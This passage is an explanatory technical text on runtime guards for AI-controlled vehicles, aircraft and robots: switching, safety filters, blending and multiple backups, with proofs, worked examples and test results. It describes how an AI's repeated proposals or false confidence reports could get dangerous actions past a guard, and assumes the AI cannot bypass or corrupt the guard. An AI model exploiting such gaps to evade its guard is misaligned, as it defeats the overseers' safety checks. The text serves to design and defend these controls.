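4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the guard deletes that command from the plan.

If the new plan fails the check or the check takes too long, the machine keeps the old plan in memory and carries out that plan's next command.

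Suppose the car from the stopping calculation is 44 metres from an obstacle, each cycle lasts 0.3 seconds and the brakes act at once. The AI proposes to hold 20 metres per second for one cycle, and the planner adds full braking after that. The car would travel 6 metres before braking and 33.3 metres while braking, a total of 39.3, so the guard accepts the plan and stores it. One cycle later the obstacle is 38 metres away, and the AI again proposes to hold its speed for a cycle. The new plan also needs 39.3 metres, so the guard rejects it and follows the stored plan. The next command in that plan is full braking, and the car stops 4.7 metres from the obstacle.

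The safety proof is the same step-by-step argument as before. The guard starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one, whatever the AI and the planner do. Hsu and colleagues describe the same reasoning for guards that simulate a fixed backup manoeuvre, where the backup can preserve safety now because the guard confirmed at an earlier check that it could.

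A guard that rejected everything would also meet this standard, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, on what they call transparency. The AI keeps full control if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the planner always finds such a plan, and the guard accepts every safe plan. A poor planner therefore reduces the machine's usefulness without making it less safe.

A test of the design used simulated groups of F-16s flying towards the same point, with neural networks from the ACAS-Xu collision-avoidance system as the planner. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass 175 feet apart. Adding a guard that required 1,500 feet of separation kept the three at least 1,602 feet apart, and kept fifteen aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. These results show that the method can handle 240 variables, far too many for a grid. They are not evidence about real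 aircraft, because the guard made its predictions with the same flight model that the simulation used.

Computing speed could also be a problem. On a laptop, the flight model ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If the laptop simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it could cover only about the next seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions. Faster code or parallel processors would allow a longer simulation.

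Unlike a verified controller, a stored plan cannot correct itself. In another test, Mehmood and colleagues assumed that the guard's readings of each robot's position and speed could be off by up to 0.1 units. The uncertainty about a robot's position could then grow from 0.1 to 0.46 units over a 3.6-second plan, while the robots had to stay 1.7 units apart. A backup controller that keeps reading its sensors could correct for such an error as it appeared.

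### Giving control back to the AI

After the backup takes over, the design must specify when the AI may act again. In an unlatched design, the guard returns control as soon as the AI's command would pass the check. In a latched design, the backup stays in control until the system meets a separate release condition. The F-16's ground-collision system, for example, holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Other systems may wait for a fixed time or for a person to reset the computer.

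The safety theorem holds for both designs, because the guard resumes its checks when the AI resumes control. But unlatched switching can cause chatter, with control passing rapidly back and forth near the edge of the safe set. For example, in a simulation of the stopping problem by Hobbs and colleagues, a spacecraft starts at rest 1.75 units from the obstacle, the main controller always commands full acceleration towards it, and the guard checks ten times a second.

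Working through the switching rule by hand shows that the main controller accelerates for 1.3 seconds, the backup brakes for 1.1 seconds, and the main controller then takes over for 0.1 seconds before the backup brakes again. Once the spacecraft reaches the edge of the obstacle, control switches every 0.2 seconds for as long as the main controller keeps commanding acceleration. This keeps the spacecraft from crossing the edge but reverses its thrusters five times a second.

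A common remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. Jäger and colleagues return control only when the robot is well inside a small region around its path. This works because their backup steers the robot back towards the path. In the stopping problem, however, full braking keeps h constant until the vehicle stops, so a guard that returned control only after h rose would brake to a standstill. The AI could then drive on only after the obstacle had moved or the vehicle had backed away.

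The handover can also cause a jolt if the AI's controller has been idle and works from old information. Sha and colleagues dealt with this problem in 1995 for software replacement. The new controller first receives live data and calculates commands that the machine does not carry out, and it takes over only after its output has settled. An AI could do the same before it takes back control from the backup.

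### What the proof assumes

The guarantee requires all of the following:

- The system starts in the safe set, or with a safe plan in memory.
- The safety rule covers every harm that matters. A rule against hitting the obstacle ahead allows an emergency stop in front of a lorry. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and their requirements forbid the recovery manoeuvre during aerial refuelling.
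- The machine and its surroundings behave as the model predicts, or within error limits that the proof allows for. On a wet road the car in the stopping calculation might brake at only 4 metres per second squared. If the guard still waited until 42.5 metres and the AI accelerated during the delay, the car would hit the obstacle at about 12 metres per second.
- The backup can do what the proof requires with the machine's real actuators, for as long as necessary. An aircraft cannot circle forever, so its fuel has to be part of the state.
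- The AI's influence between checks stays within the limits used in the calculation. The machine carries out the same command that the guard checked, or the AI cannot accelerate harder than the guard assumes.
- Every check finishes on time, and the calculation covers the whole period until the backup could next take effect.
- The AI cannot bypass, delay or corrupt the guard or the backup.
- The computers, the switch and the actuators work. Yang and colleagues state that the Simplex architecture is not intended to tolerate hardware failures, so designers have to add duplicate hardware or other protection.
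- The safe set is correct, and the guard's software does what the proof describes.
- The guard knows the true state of the system, or knows how wrong its measurements could be.

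## Where the proofs stop: uncertain sensing, false alarms and repeated proposals

The switching theorem assumes that the guard has correct information about the machine's state. In practice, a guard may have to check a command using noisy readings, a limited number of simulations or a learned model. The check is then a statistical test that sometimes gives the wrong answer. Wan and colleagues worked out how such errors affect the guarantee, starting with the case of an AI that can try again after a rejection.

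### Repeated proposals

Suppose a guard wrongly admits a dangerous proposal 5% of the time. The AI proposes ten actions in turn, all dangerous, and the machine carries out the first that passes. If the guard's errors are independent, it rejects all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, so a dangerous action gets through with probability 0.40. With fifty proposals, the probability is 0.92. Many planners routinely generate several candidates or propose again after a rejection, so this can happen even when the AI is not looking for a way past the guard.

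If the guard's errors are not independent, the chance of at least one error in ten proposals can be anywhere from 5%, when it is wrong about all of them or none, to 50%, when it is never wrong about more than one. A designer can allow for the worst case by making each test stricter. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.5% per proposal keeps the chance of an error in ten proposals at or below 5%. But this works only if the number of proposals is limited, and a stricter test also rejects more good actions.

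Checking each proposal several times can also fail, because the checks tend to go wrong together, at least when language models do the checking. Two perception systems facing the same hard scene have a similar problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studies systems that generate many answers to a problem and submit one that a checker prefers. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

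Iyengar also shows that extra attempts eventually stop helping, because the submitted answer can be no more reliable than the average accepted one. Suppose 1% of an AI's attempts at a hard problem are right, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 90 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so only 15% of the accepted answers are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that, in practice too, the more attempts it took before an answer passed the checker, the more likely that answer was to be wrong. If a machine retries until some command passes, that command is most likely to be wrong in the situations its AI handles worst.

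### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to have the guard decide which actions count as safe before it considers any proposal. The AI may then choose any action in this set, and the backup takes over if it chooses anything else. Repeated proposals can't get a dangerous action through unless the set already contains one, in which case a malicious or unlucky AI may find it. For the worst possible AI, the probability of carrying out a dangerous proposal therefore equals the probability that the set contains a dangerous action. A guard can offer a guarantee that holds for every AI only if it controls this probability.

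The guard builds the set by tracking every state consistent with its measurements and admitting only actions that are safe in all of them. If radar places an obstacle between 58 and 62 metres away, the guard admits only commands that are safe at 58 metres. If the obstacle is actually at 57 metres, the set may include unsafe commands, but further proposals do not give the guard more chances to err.

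Over a whole run, the probability of breaking the safety rule is then at most Γ + Σε + η, where:

- Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the guard's set of possible states.
- ε is the probability, at a single check, that the guard admits an action that is not safe in all of those states. Σ means that the values for all the checks are added up.
- η is the probability that the engineers' design-time argument fails, for example because the backup cannot do what they proved it could.

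None of these terms refers to the AI. The bound holds even for an AI that knows the true state and tries to cause harm, and even if someone replaces the AI in the middle of a run.

The middle term can easily become the largest. At ten checks a second, an ε of one in a million adds 3.6 percentage points to the risk of a one-hour run. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend an exact calculation with no random element. This makes ε zero, so the state estimate is the only statistical part of the guard.

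If a guard estimates 13 quantities with a 95% interval for each, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 intervals contain the true values is only 51%. Raising that chance to 95% requires intervals about one and a half times as wide. The guard also must not relax its rules based on what the AI reports. If it skips the check whenever the AI reports high confidence, an AI that always reports high confidence is never checked.

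### When two situations look alike

The less the sensors reveal, the more states the guard has to allow for, and the fewer actions are safe in all of them. Wan and colleagues prove that every guard faces a version of this trade-off.

Imagine a car driving into low sun. In situation A the road is empty and it is safe to continue. In situation B a pedestrian is standing in the glare and it is not. The theorem says that

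α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here α is the guard's risk limit, the highest probability with which it may admit a dangerous action in situation B. β is the highest probability with which it may refuse to let the car continue in situation A. δ measures how different the two situations look to the sensors. It is the largest difference, over all yes-or-no tests on the sensor data, between the probability of a "yes" in A and in B. δ is 0 if the data are identical and 1 if they always show which situation the car is in.

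In situation A, the guard lets the car continue with probability at least 1 − β. Because the guard decides from the sensor data alone, the probability that it lets the car continue in situation B is lower by at most δ, so it is at least 1 − β − δ. Continuing is dangerous in situation B, so this probability must not exceed α. Rearranging gives the inequality.

Suppose the glare is so strong that δ is 0.1. A guard that lets the car continue on 95% of empty roads will also let it continue at least 85% of the time when the pedestrian is there. A guard that lets it continue past the pedestrian no more than 1% of the time will stop it on at least 89% of empty roads. Keeping both error rates at or below 5% requires a δ of at least 0.9.

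Wan, Du and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* that, if a sensor's noise follows a bell curve, keeping false alarms and missed dangers to 5% each requires the safe and unsafe values to be 3.29 standard deviations apart. For a distance sensor with a standard deviation of 1 metre, that is 3.29 metres. Averaging ten independent readings reduces the required gap to about 1 metre, but at ten readings a second, the car travels 20 metres while collecting them. Averaging doesn't help if the safe and unsafe situations produce identical data.

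The same paper shows that a sensor can be good enough to tell two situations apart and still be useless for certifying an action. For example, whether a car can stop depends on both the distance to the obstacle and the grip of the road. A very precise distance sensor can tell a near obstacle on ice from a far one on dry asphalt, but the guard cannot certify a speed if the grip could be anything.

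Sensor errors caused by an attacker are worse than noise because they have no stable rate to put into a risk calculation. An attacker who controls enough sensor channels can make a safe and an unsafe situation look identical. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves that every guard relying on those channels must then give up either safety or availability.

The theorem still allows safe operation. Engineers can rule out situation B in advance, for example by fencing off the road. The backup can take over. Or the car can do something that is safe in both situations, such as driving more slowly. If a pedestrian might be 15 metres ahead, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared cannot stop in time from 20 metres per second, but from 10 metres per second it needs only about 6 metres. In permit-or-override control, this last option is available only if the AI itself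 proposes the lower speed.

### How many interventions are justified

Most of a very accurate guard's interventions can be unnecessary if real danger is rare. The numbers here are illustrative. In the earlier example, a guard that checks ten times a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time, raises one false alarm about every 28 hours, or 360 in 10,000 hours. If real danger arises once in those 10,000 hours and the guard catches 99% of such cases, it makes an average of 0.99 justified interventions for every 360 false ones, so only about one intervention in 365 is justified.

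The share of interventions that are justified falls as the AI improves. If the AI becomes ten times safer and the guard stays the same, about one intervention in 3,600 is justified. With the original AI, the chance of a false alarm would have to fall to about one in 364 million per check for half of the interventions to be justified. The calculation is too pessimistic if errors come in bursts, because ten wrong checks in a row cause only one stop. With bursts of ten and the same error rate, about one intervention in 37 is justified.

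Whether people will tolerate such a ratio depends on how disruptive an intervention is. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of the F-16's ground-collision system, one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time failure monitors saved and lost for simulated robot arms controlled by AI models. When a monitor predicted failure, the robot stopped, someone reset the scene, and the robot started again. With one of the AI models, a simple monitor for lack of progress caught failures an average of 87 steps before the time limit, which saved as much time as 0.09 of a reset. A false alarm lost as much time as 1.24 resets, because the robot also had to repeat work that would have succeeded. The monitor therefore had to catch about 14 failures to make up for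 one false alarm.

About 14% of runs failed, so the monitor should have interrupted no more than about 1% of the successful ones. It interrupted 7%. Even if it had recognised every failure at the first step, the limit would have been only 2.0 to 3.3%, depending on the AI model and the timing of the false alarms.

These failures did little harm, because the robot only ran out of time. Where a failure could injure someone, far more false alarms would be worth accepting. The type of intervention also matters. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replaced the reset with a short scripted recovery movement, after which the AI carried on, the monitors' net penalty fell by a factor of 3 to 13, but it was still not clearly lower than the penalty for never intervening for either of the main AI models.

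Some newer monitors limit the probability of a false alarm over a whole run instead of at each check. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tested two such monitors and found false alarms in at most 11.4% and 3.5% of runs from any one starting state, within the limit set in advance. This kind of guarantee does not cover missed detections. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) guarantees the false-alarm rate of a similar monitor but relies on experiments to show how accurately it raises the alarm.

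### What worst-case margins cost

A proof can also fail because the model of the machine is wrong. Engineers can build a more detailed model, but Hobbs and colleagues note that this can take exhaustive work and that the new model sometimes predicts less accurately than the simpler one.

Engineers usually deal with this uncertainty by designing the guard for the worst case. They set limits, such as a braking rate of at least 4 metres per second squared or a position error of at most a metre, and prove that the guard keeps the machine safe as long as the real values stay within them. One way to do this is to add a margin to the safety condition, as *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) does for mismatches between the model and the real system.

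A larger safety margin lets the AI act less often. In the earlier stopping calculation, the guard took control 42.5 metres from the obstacle, assuming a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared. To allow for a wet road, where the rate is 4, it has to take control at 60.7 metres. On dry days it then interrupts the AI 18 metres earlier than necessary. If traffic leaves only 42.5 metres of clear road, the car has to slow from 20 to about 16 metres per second. A guard that could measure the road's grip would need the larger margin only in the wet.

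Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, compared several ways of adding such margins. They used safety filters, which adjust the AI's command instead of replacing it, on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to fly around an obstacle. Each filter made 1,000 flights at each level of error in the drone's estimate of its own state. These are the results for the larger of the two levels they report in detail:

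| Filter | Unsafe flights | Flights that ran out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trusts the estimate | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Command must be safe for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for the drone's motion only | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) developed the second filter in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*. It can leave the drone stuck in front of an obstacle, because if the drone might be slightly to the left or right of the obstacle's centre, no single turn is right for both cases. The last two filters avoid this by giving up part of the worst-case guarantee. For the third, a calculation can confirm afterwards that a particular command was safe for every possible state, but some commands may not pass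 it. The learned margin has no formal guarantee.

Rober and colleagues also tested the learned margin on a four-legged robot that underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot avoided the obstacles in all ten trials with the learned margin and in seven out of ten with the standard filter. But they had set the filter's error limits to cover both errors. On a public road, engineers have to choose such limits without knowing the largest error the car will meet.

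If the sensing error is large, the original guarantee may not hold even when the assumed limit on that error is correct. For one family of filters, *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that the system stays in its safe set when the uncertainty is small. Above a threshold, the proof shows only that the system stays in a larger set, which extends beyond the original boundary. Obstacles then need an extra buffer, which further reduces the space in which the AI can operate.

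### Hazards nobody specified

Margins protect against errors in quantities that the designers thought to include, but not against harms missing from the safety rule. A guard that checks only the distance to obstacles will let a car drive into floodwater or stop on a railway crossing, and a larger distance margin will not change that. The bound Γ + Σε + η has the same gap, because it limits only the probability of breaking the stated rule.

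Hobbs and colleagues write that engineers can rarely put the whole constraint set into one formula. For example, the F-16 system's basic rule compares the predicted recovery path with the terrain, but the designers also had to forbid the recovery manoeuvre during landings, at very low speeds, when the aircraft's nose is too high relative to the airflow, and after the failure of a subsystem that the guard relies on. These conditions came from knowledge of how people fly the aircraft and how it fails, not from the geometry of the ground, so a proof about the terrain calculation could not have revealed that one was missing.

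### When no safe action remains

The theorem also does not cover a machine that is already outside its safe set. For example, a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked van 15 metres in front of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. With full braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car hits the pedestrian at 12.6 metres per second. Even if the guard detects this correctly and switches at once, no available command satisfies the rule.

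Engineers have to design the guard's response separately for when the system is already outside its safe set. Hobbs and colleagues point out that steering back towards the safe set is not necessarily the best physical response, and they cite a method that instead minimises the damage from an unavoidable collision. A backup that engineers verified only for states inside the safe set may do worse in this situation than the AI it replaces.

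In the robot-arm simulations, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues looked for the point at which it became too late to act. They replayed saved moments from 66 failed runs many times each, either letting the AI continue or using the scripted recovery first. In 32 of the runs, they found no moment from which either response gave the even chance of success they required. In the other 34, the last such moment came at a median of step 64 of 220, but the lack-of-progress monitor raised its alarms on failing runs at step 133 on average. A different recovery movement might have rescued more runs.

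Designers can keep a car out of some of these states by making the guard assume that a pedestrian is hidden behind every parked van. The car would then have to pass each van at no more than 15.5 metres per second to be able to stop within 15 metres, and more slowly still if the brakes have any delay, even though there would almost never be a pedestrian there.

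## Controls between permit and override: correcting, blending and choosing among backups

Full braking is often more than safety requires. When the AI's command fails the check, a guard can instead correct the command, mix it with the backup's command, or choose among several backups. Engineers can prove safety for some versions of each method, but under different conditions.

### The smallest safe correction

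A safety filter sends the machine the allowed command closest to the one the AI proposed. In the standard version, which both Hobbs and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues describe, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle:

choose u to minimise (u − u_AI)², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0.

Here u_AI is the AI's command, and u is any command the machine can carry out. As in the stopping calculation, h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The derivative dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under the command u. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The simplest choice is α(h) = kh, where k is a positive constant.

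The constraint is called the control barrier condition. With α(h) = kh, h may fall at a rate of at most k times its current value. It can therefore fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly close to it, and not at all at the boundary itself, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

The proof also requires that some available command always meets the condition. A function h with this property is a control barrier function. In the stopping problem, full braking always meets the condition because it keeps h constant.

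Suppose the vehicle in that problem is at x = −12, or 12 units from the obstacle, and is moving towards it at speed 4. Its acceleration u can be anything from −1 to +1. Then h = −2x − v² = 24 − 16 = 8, and h changes at a rate of −2v(1 + u) = −8(1 + u). With k = 0.5, the condition becomes

−8(1 + u) + 4 ≥ 0, so u ≤ −0.5.

If the AI asks for full acceleration, +1, the filter commands −0.5. If the AI asks for −0.8, the filter leaves the command alone.

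A switch that checks ten times a second would permit +1 in this state, because h would still be about 6.4 at the next check. If the AI kept commanding +1, the switch would let the vehicle accelerate for 0.4 seconds, to a speed of 4.4, and then brake at −1. The filter starts braking immediately at −0.5, increases the braking to about −0.8, and then eases off as the vehicle slowly approaches the obstacle.

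### Correcting early or late

The constant k determines how early the filter acts. At speed 4, the vehicle needs 8 units to stop. With k = 0.5, the filter starts to reduce a full-acceleration command 24 units from the obstacle, and closer than 16 units it makes the vehicle slow down. With k = 5, the filter permits full acceleration until the vehicle is 9.6 units away, but then corrects more sharply.

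Gentle correction therefore leaves the AI with somewhat less freedom. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated switches and filters on the same vehicle, the filters were slightly more conservative because of the α term. A designer can reduce this difference by raising k, but only up to a point if the filter acts at intervals. Hsu and colleagues' proof requires k to be less than one divided by the interval, so with ten checks a second k must be below 10. With a higher k, the condition could allow h to fall below zero before the next check.

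Sources disagree about whether filters chatter. Hobbs and colleagues write that filtering eliminates the chatter of a switch, while Jäger and colleagues list chattering near the boundary as a drawback of filters. Both can be right, depending on the quality of the measurements. With exact measurements of the state, the filter's correction grows smoothly from zero. With noisy measurements, the limit on u moves with the noise, and a higher k makes it move more. In the stopping problem at speed 1, an error of 0.2 in h shifts the limit by 0.05 if k is 0.5 and by 0.5 if k is 5.

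The hardest part is usually finding a suitable h. The distance to the obstacle, −x, is unsuitable because it changes at a rate of −v, which the current acceleration does not immediately affect. The barrier condition would then contain no u for the filter to choose. Hsu and colleagues describe finding a valid function efficiently as an open research problem, particularly for complex robots and settings with many moving agents.

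The optimisation can also fail or take too long. It is fast when the command enters the equations of motion linearly, but Jäger and colleagues note that for other machines it is hard to guarantee that the calculation finishes on time. Hobbs and colleagues recommend having a backup controller ready in case the filter finds no allowed command. Hsu and colleagues show that every provably safe filter can be analysed as preserving the option of a fallback, even if the machine never uses the fallback.

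A filter can also leave a machine safe but stuck. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) gives the exact conditions under which a filter creates resting points that the original controller was not designed to have, and shows that for the standard filter these points lie on the boundary of the safe set. For example, a robot's controller might always steer straight towards a goal directly behind a round pillar. When the robot reaches the pillar, the closest safe command to "straight ahead" is "stop", so it stays there.

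### When the backup decides what counts as safe

If nobody can find a formula for h, the filter can simulate the backup from the current state and use the smallest safety margin along the simulated path as h. The filter then corrects the AI's command so that this margin does not shrink too fast. The simulated path determines the constraint even if the machine never follows it.

How freely the AI can act therefore depends on how good the backup is. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of filter with two switching designs and finds that all three may intervene when the AI could have continued safely, because they judge safety largely by whether the backup could succeed.

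A car approaching a level crossing must not stop on the tracks, but its backup may only be able to brake to a halt. The switch described earlier, called model predictive shielding, simulates one more AI command followed by the backup. It would stop the car before the crossing every time, even if no train is coming, because braking a moment later would leave the car on the tracks.

The other switching design, called gatekeeper, looks for the longest time the car could follow the AI before handing over to the backup. It might find that the car could drive for three more seconds, then brake and stop safely on the far side, and so let the AI continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the AI's command alone in every state where model predictive shielding does. But to use the extra freedom, the guard has to predict the AI's commands for several seconds instead of one cycle. That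 is easier if the AI submits a complete path than if it is a neural network whose next command depends on the next camera image.

### Averaging two commands

Blending gives the machine a weighted average of the two commands:

u = (1 − λ) × AI's command + λ × backup's command.

The weight λ runs from 0, where the AI has full control, to 1, where the backup does. As *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out, switching is the special case in which λ is always 0 or 1.

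Blending is common in shared control, where a person and an automatic system operate a machine together. The weight given to each one's commands often depends on the system's confidence in its estimate of the person's goal. According to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), linear blending remains one of the most widely used ways to combine the two sets of commands, although it is prone to failure in cluttered scenes.

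The average of two safe commands can be unsafe. Suppose a two-metre-wide obstacle stands directly in a robot's path. The AI plans to pass 2 metres to the left of its centre, and the backup plans to pass 2 metres to the right. With equal weights, the robot drives into the middle of the obstacle. Treating the robot as a point, it hits the obstacle for every weight λ between 0.25 and 0.75. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) describes the same problem for whole trajectories. The problem arises because the set of safe paths is not convex, meaning that a weighted average of two safe paths need not be safe.

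Some commands cannot be averaged. On a grid, no single command lies halfway between one controller's "up" and another's "right". The 2019 paper on shared control handles this by making the commands random, so that the robot moves up with some probability and right otherwise. This makes the blend well defined, but a random choice is no safer than the commands it chooses from.

One response is to put a guard around the blend. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) considers an inattentive driver who looks up, wrongly expects a crash and jerks the wheel. Plain blending then produces an unsafe path, while a collision guard that ignores unsafe inputs keeps the car safe. But when the same car has to merge into heavy traffic, the automatic system finds no route that is safe enough, and the guard overrides the driver indefinitely, so the car never moves.

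### A blend that can be proved safe

The left-right collision happens when the weight does not respond to the danger. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid it by making λ depend on h, the margin along the backup's simulated path:

λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0, where β is a positive constant.

At the boundary of the safe set, h is 0 and λ is 1, so the backup has complete control. Since the backup keeps the system in the safe set, no sequence of AI commands can move it outside. If the AI steers left and the backup steers right, the robot may at first continue straight ahead. As it approaches the obstacle, h falls and the backup gains weight, until the robot turns right while it still has room. The robot therefore doesn't take the AI's route to the left, even though that route was also safe.

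Blending needs less computation than a filter based on the same simulation, because it uses only the value of h. The filter must also compute how the whole simulated path would shift with a small change in the state, which takes a lot of computation for an aircraft model.

However, a blend also alters commands that were already safe. With β = 0.1, the vehicle at x = −12 and speed 4 has a λ of 0.45. The three methods then give these commands:

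| Guard | AI asks for +1 | AI asks for −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, ten checks a second | +1 | −0.8 |
| Filter, k = 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Blend, β = 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.9 |

Jäger and colleagues consider blending hard to certify. Conflicting commands may cancel and create unintended resting points, which makes it difficult to design weights that let engineers prove the whole system both safe and stable. In the stopping problem, an AI command of +1 and a backup command of −1 cancel when λ is 0.5, which happens at an h of about 6.9. A vehicle at rest 3.5 units from the obstacle would therefore stay there despite the AI's command for full acceleration, although it could safely move closer and the filter would let it do so.

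This does not contradict the proof by Singletary and colleagues, which concerns staying in the safe set and does not guarantee that the vehicle will make progress. Jäger and colleagues also warn that making a blend safe in every state may require the backup to engage earlier than necessary.

### Blending in flight

Singletary and colleagues tested their blend in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. A human pilot replaced the AI and deliberately tried to break the limits. The backup was a level 180-degree turn. Over five flights, the system completed all 14 planned tests, which combined altitude limits, an airspace boundary the aircraft must not cross, and g-force limits.

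In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed within its limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed against both. λ always stayed below 1, so the pilot never lost control entirely. But when the pilot held the aircraft against a limit, it bounced gently up and down as authority moved back and forth between pilot and backup. A steeper increase in λ would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot less control. The system also activated further from the altitude floor than necessary.

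The system enforced the g-force limit by capping the g-force it commanded at 4, without blending. The measured g-force still exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed.

Having a pilot deliberately try to break the limits is a good test of a guarantee that is supposed to hold for any command. But the limits were simple and the aircraft's instruments supplied its position, so these flights provide little evidence about guards that have to find obstacles with cameras.

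### Several backups for one hazard

A single backup may work poorly in some situations, and a guard that can choose among several can leave the AI more freedom. Jäger and colleagues propose such a design, the multi-candidate Simplex architecture, as an alternative to filters and blending. The guard allows the AI's command if at least one backup could recover afterwards. If none could, it hands control to the backup that most recently passed this check.

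The delivery robot has two backup controllers, chosen from 24 versions of a path-following controller. The slower one drives at up to 1 metre per second and can recover from more states, while the faster one drives at up to 1.5 metres per second and usually recovers sooner. The guard can start a recovery with the slower backup and switch to the faster one once the robot reaches a state from which the faster one is certified to recover. It never switches back during the same recovery, so it cannot alternate between them.

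In an idealised simulation, Jäger and colleagues reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per design. With only the faster backup, the guard took over at an average of 39 centimetres from the path. Adding the second backup let the guard take over later, at 44 centimetres, and average recovery time rose from 2.3 to 2.5 seconds. The robot stayed within its one-metre limit in every run.

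On the physical robot, with the guard predicting half a second ahead, the designs with a single backup handled 86 interventions on circular tracks without a violation. The design with two backups broke the one-metre limit in 3 of 43 interventions, reaching 1.11 metres at worst. According to Jäger and colleagues, this happened when the guard switched directly to the faster backup during a recovery. There were no violations when the guard predicted 0.75 seconds ahead, but the two-backup design was tested in only 24 interventions at that setting. The extra freedom of a second backup probably used up some of the margin that had compensated for errors in the model.

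They then put the two-backup guard around a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, using a prediction time of 0.6 seconds, which the earlier trials had not covered. In three runs on an urban course, the guard intervened briefly about once per run, and the robot stayed within 41 centimetres of its path. The network rarely needed the guard on this course, so the runs are weak evidence of how reliably the guard would catch a serious failure.

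A guard can also choose a backup and then correct the AI's command. The guard in *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) simulates a set of fallback manoeuvres in parallel and discards those that would break a safety rule. From the rest, it picks the one that leaves the widest range of allowed commands, then finds the command in that range closest to the AI's. This can help when a road suddenly turns icy and a car may no longer be able to brake but might still be able to steer into an empty lane.

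The guard chooses a backup manoeuvre without considering the AI's command. It may therefore correct a command that another manoeuvre would have allowed unchanged, if that other manoeuvre allows a narrower range of commands overall.

The guarantee is also weaker than that of the Simplex architecture. It covers the chosen manoeuvre only for the length of the simulation, given the obstacles detected so far. After the next sensor reading, the guard might find no safe manoeuvre and have to fall back on an emergency response. To rule this out, Kim and colleagues require, among other conditions, backups that are certified to end in a state that stays safe indefinitely. Such backups are hard to construct when the robot discovers its surroundings as it moves.

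### Several hazards and several levels

A machine may also need several backups because it faces several hazards. An aircraft may have one guard against hitting the ground, another against hitting other aircraft and a third against leaving its permitted airspace. These guards can conflict even when each is correct. For example, if a low aircraft descended to avoid an oncoming one, it would hit the ground. In some states the aircraft can escape either hazard alone, but no single manoeuvre avoids both.

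Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to deal with this. In one, the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System combines protection against ground and mid-air collisions, so it can rule out mid-air escape manoeuvres that would lead into the ground. Combining them gives better solutions but takes a lot of money and time.

The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture keeps the guards separate and deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. Engineers can verify and replace each guard individually, but the component that chooses between them becomes harder to verify. The aircraft may also break the less important rule, for example by leaving its permitted airspace to avoid hitting the ground.

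Singletary and colleagues avoided the conflict in their flight tests by combining the rules before choosing a response. They took the smallest individual safety margin as the overall margin and used one backup, the level turn, which respects both the altitude limits and the airspace boundary. This method works only if a single manoeuvre can respect all the combined rules.

Guards can also work at different levels of decision-making. Hobbs and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft with guards at four levels, each with its own monitor and backup. The lowest keeps the aircraft stable, the next checks the commands for following a route, the third checks the points along the route, and the highest checks which tasks the aircraft takes on.

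A guard that checks only individual movements can miss an unsafe plan. A self-driving car could drive into a closed area without any dangerous steering or braking command. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), an upper guard checks proposed high-level commands against restricted regions, progress between checkpoints and the trip's remaining budget. A lower guard monitors the distance and time to a collision and the margin to the edge of the road.

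The levels still depend on each other. If the lower guard forces a long detour around an obstacle, the car may no longer have enough energy for a plan that the upper guard approved. The upper guard therefore has to recheck the plan after a detour or keep some energy in reserve.

### No memory of earlier commands

These methods respond to the machine's present situation and don't account for how well the AI has been performing. In the stopping problem, the filter changes +1 to −0.5 no matter how many bad commands the AI has already given. In the flight tests, λ measured how close the aircraft was to a limit, so a pilot who had just spent a minute trying to cross that limit regained full control by turning away. The delivery robot's main controller likewise regains control once the robot is near its path, even if the fault that caused the intervention is still present.

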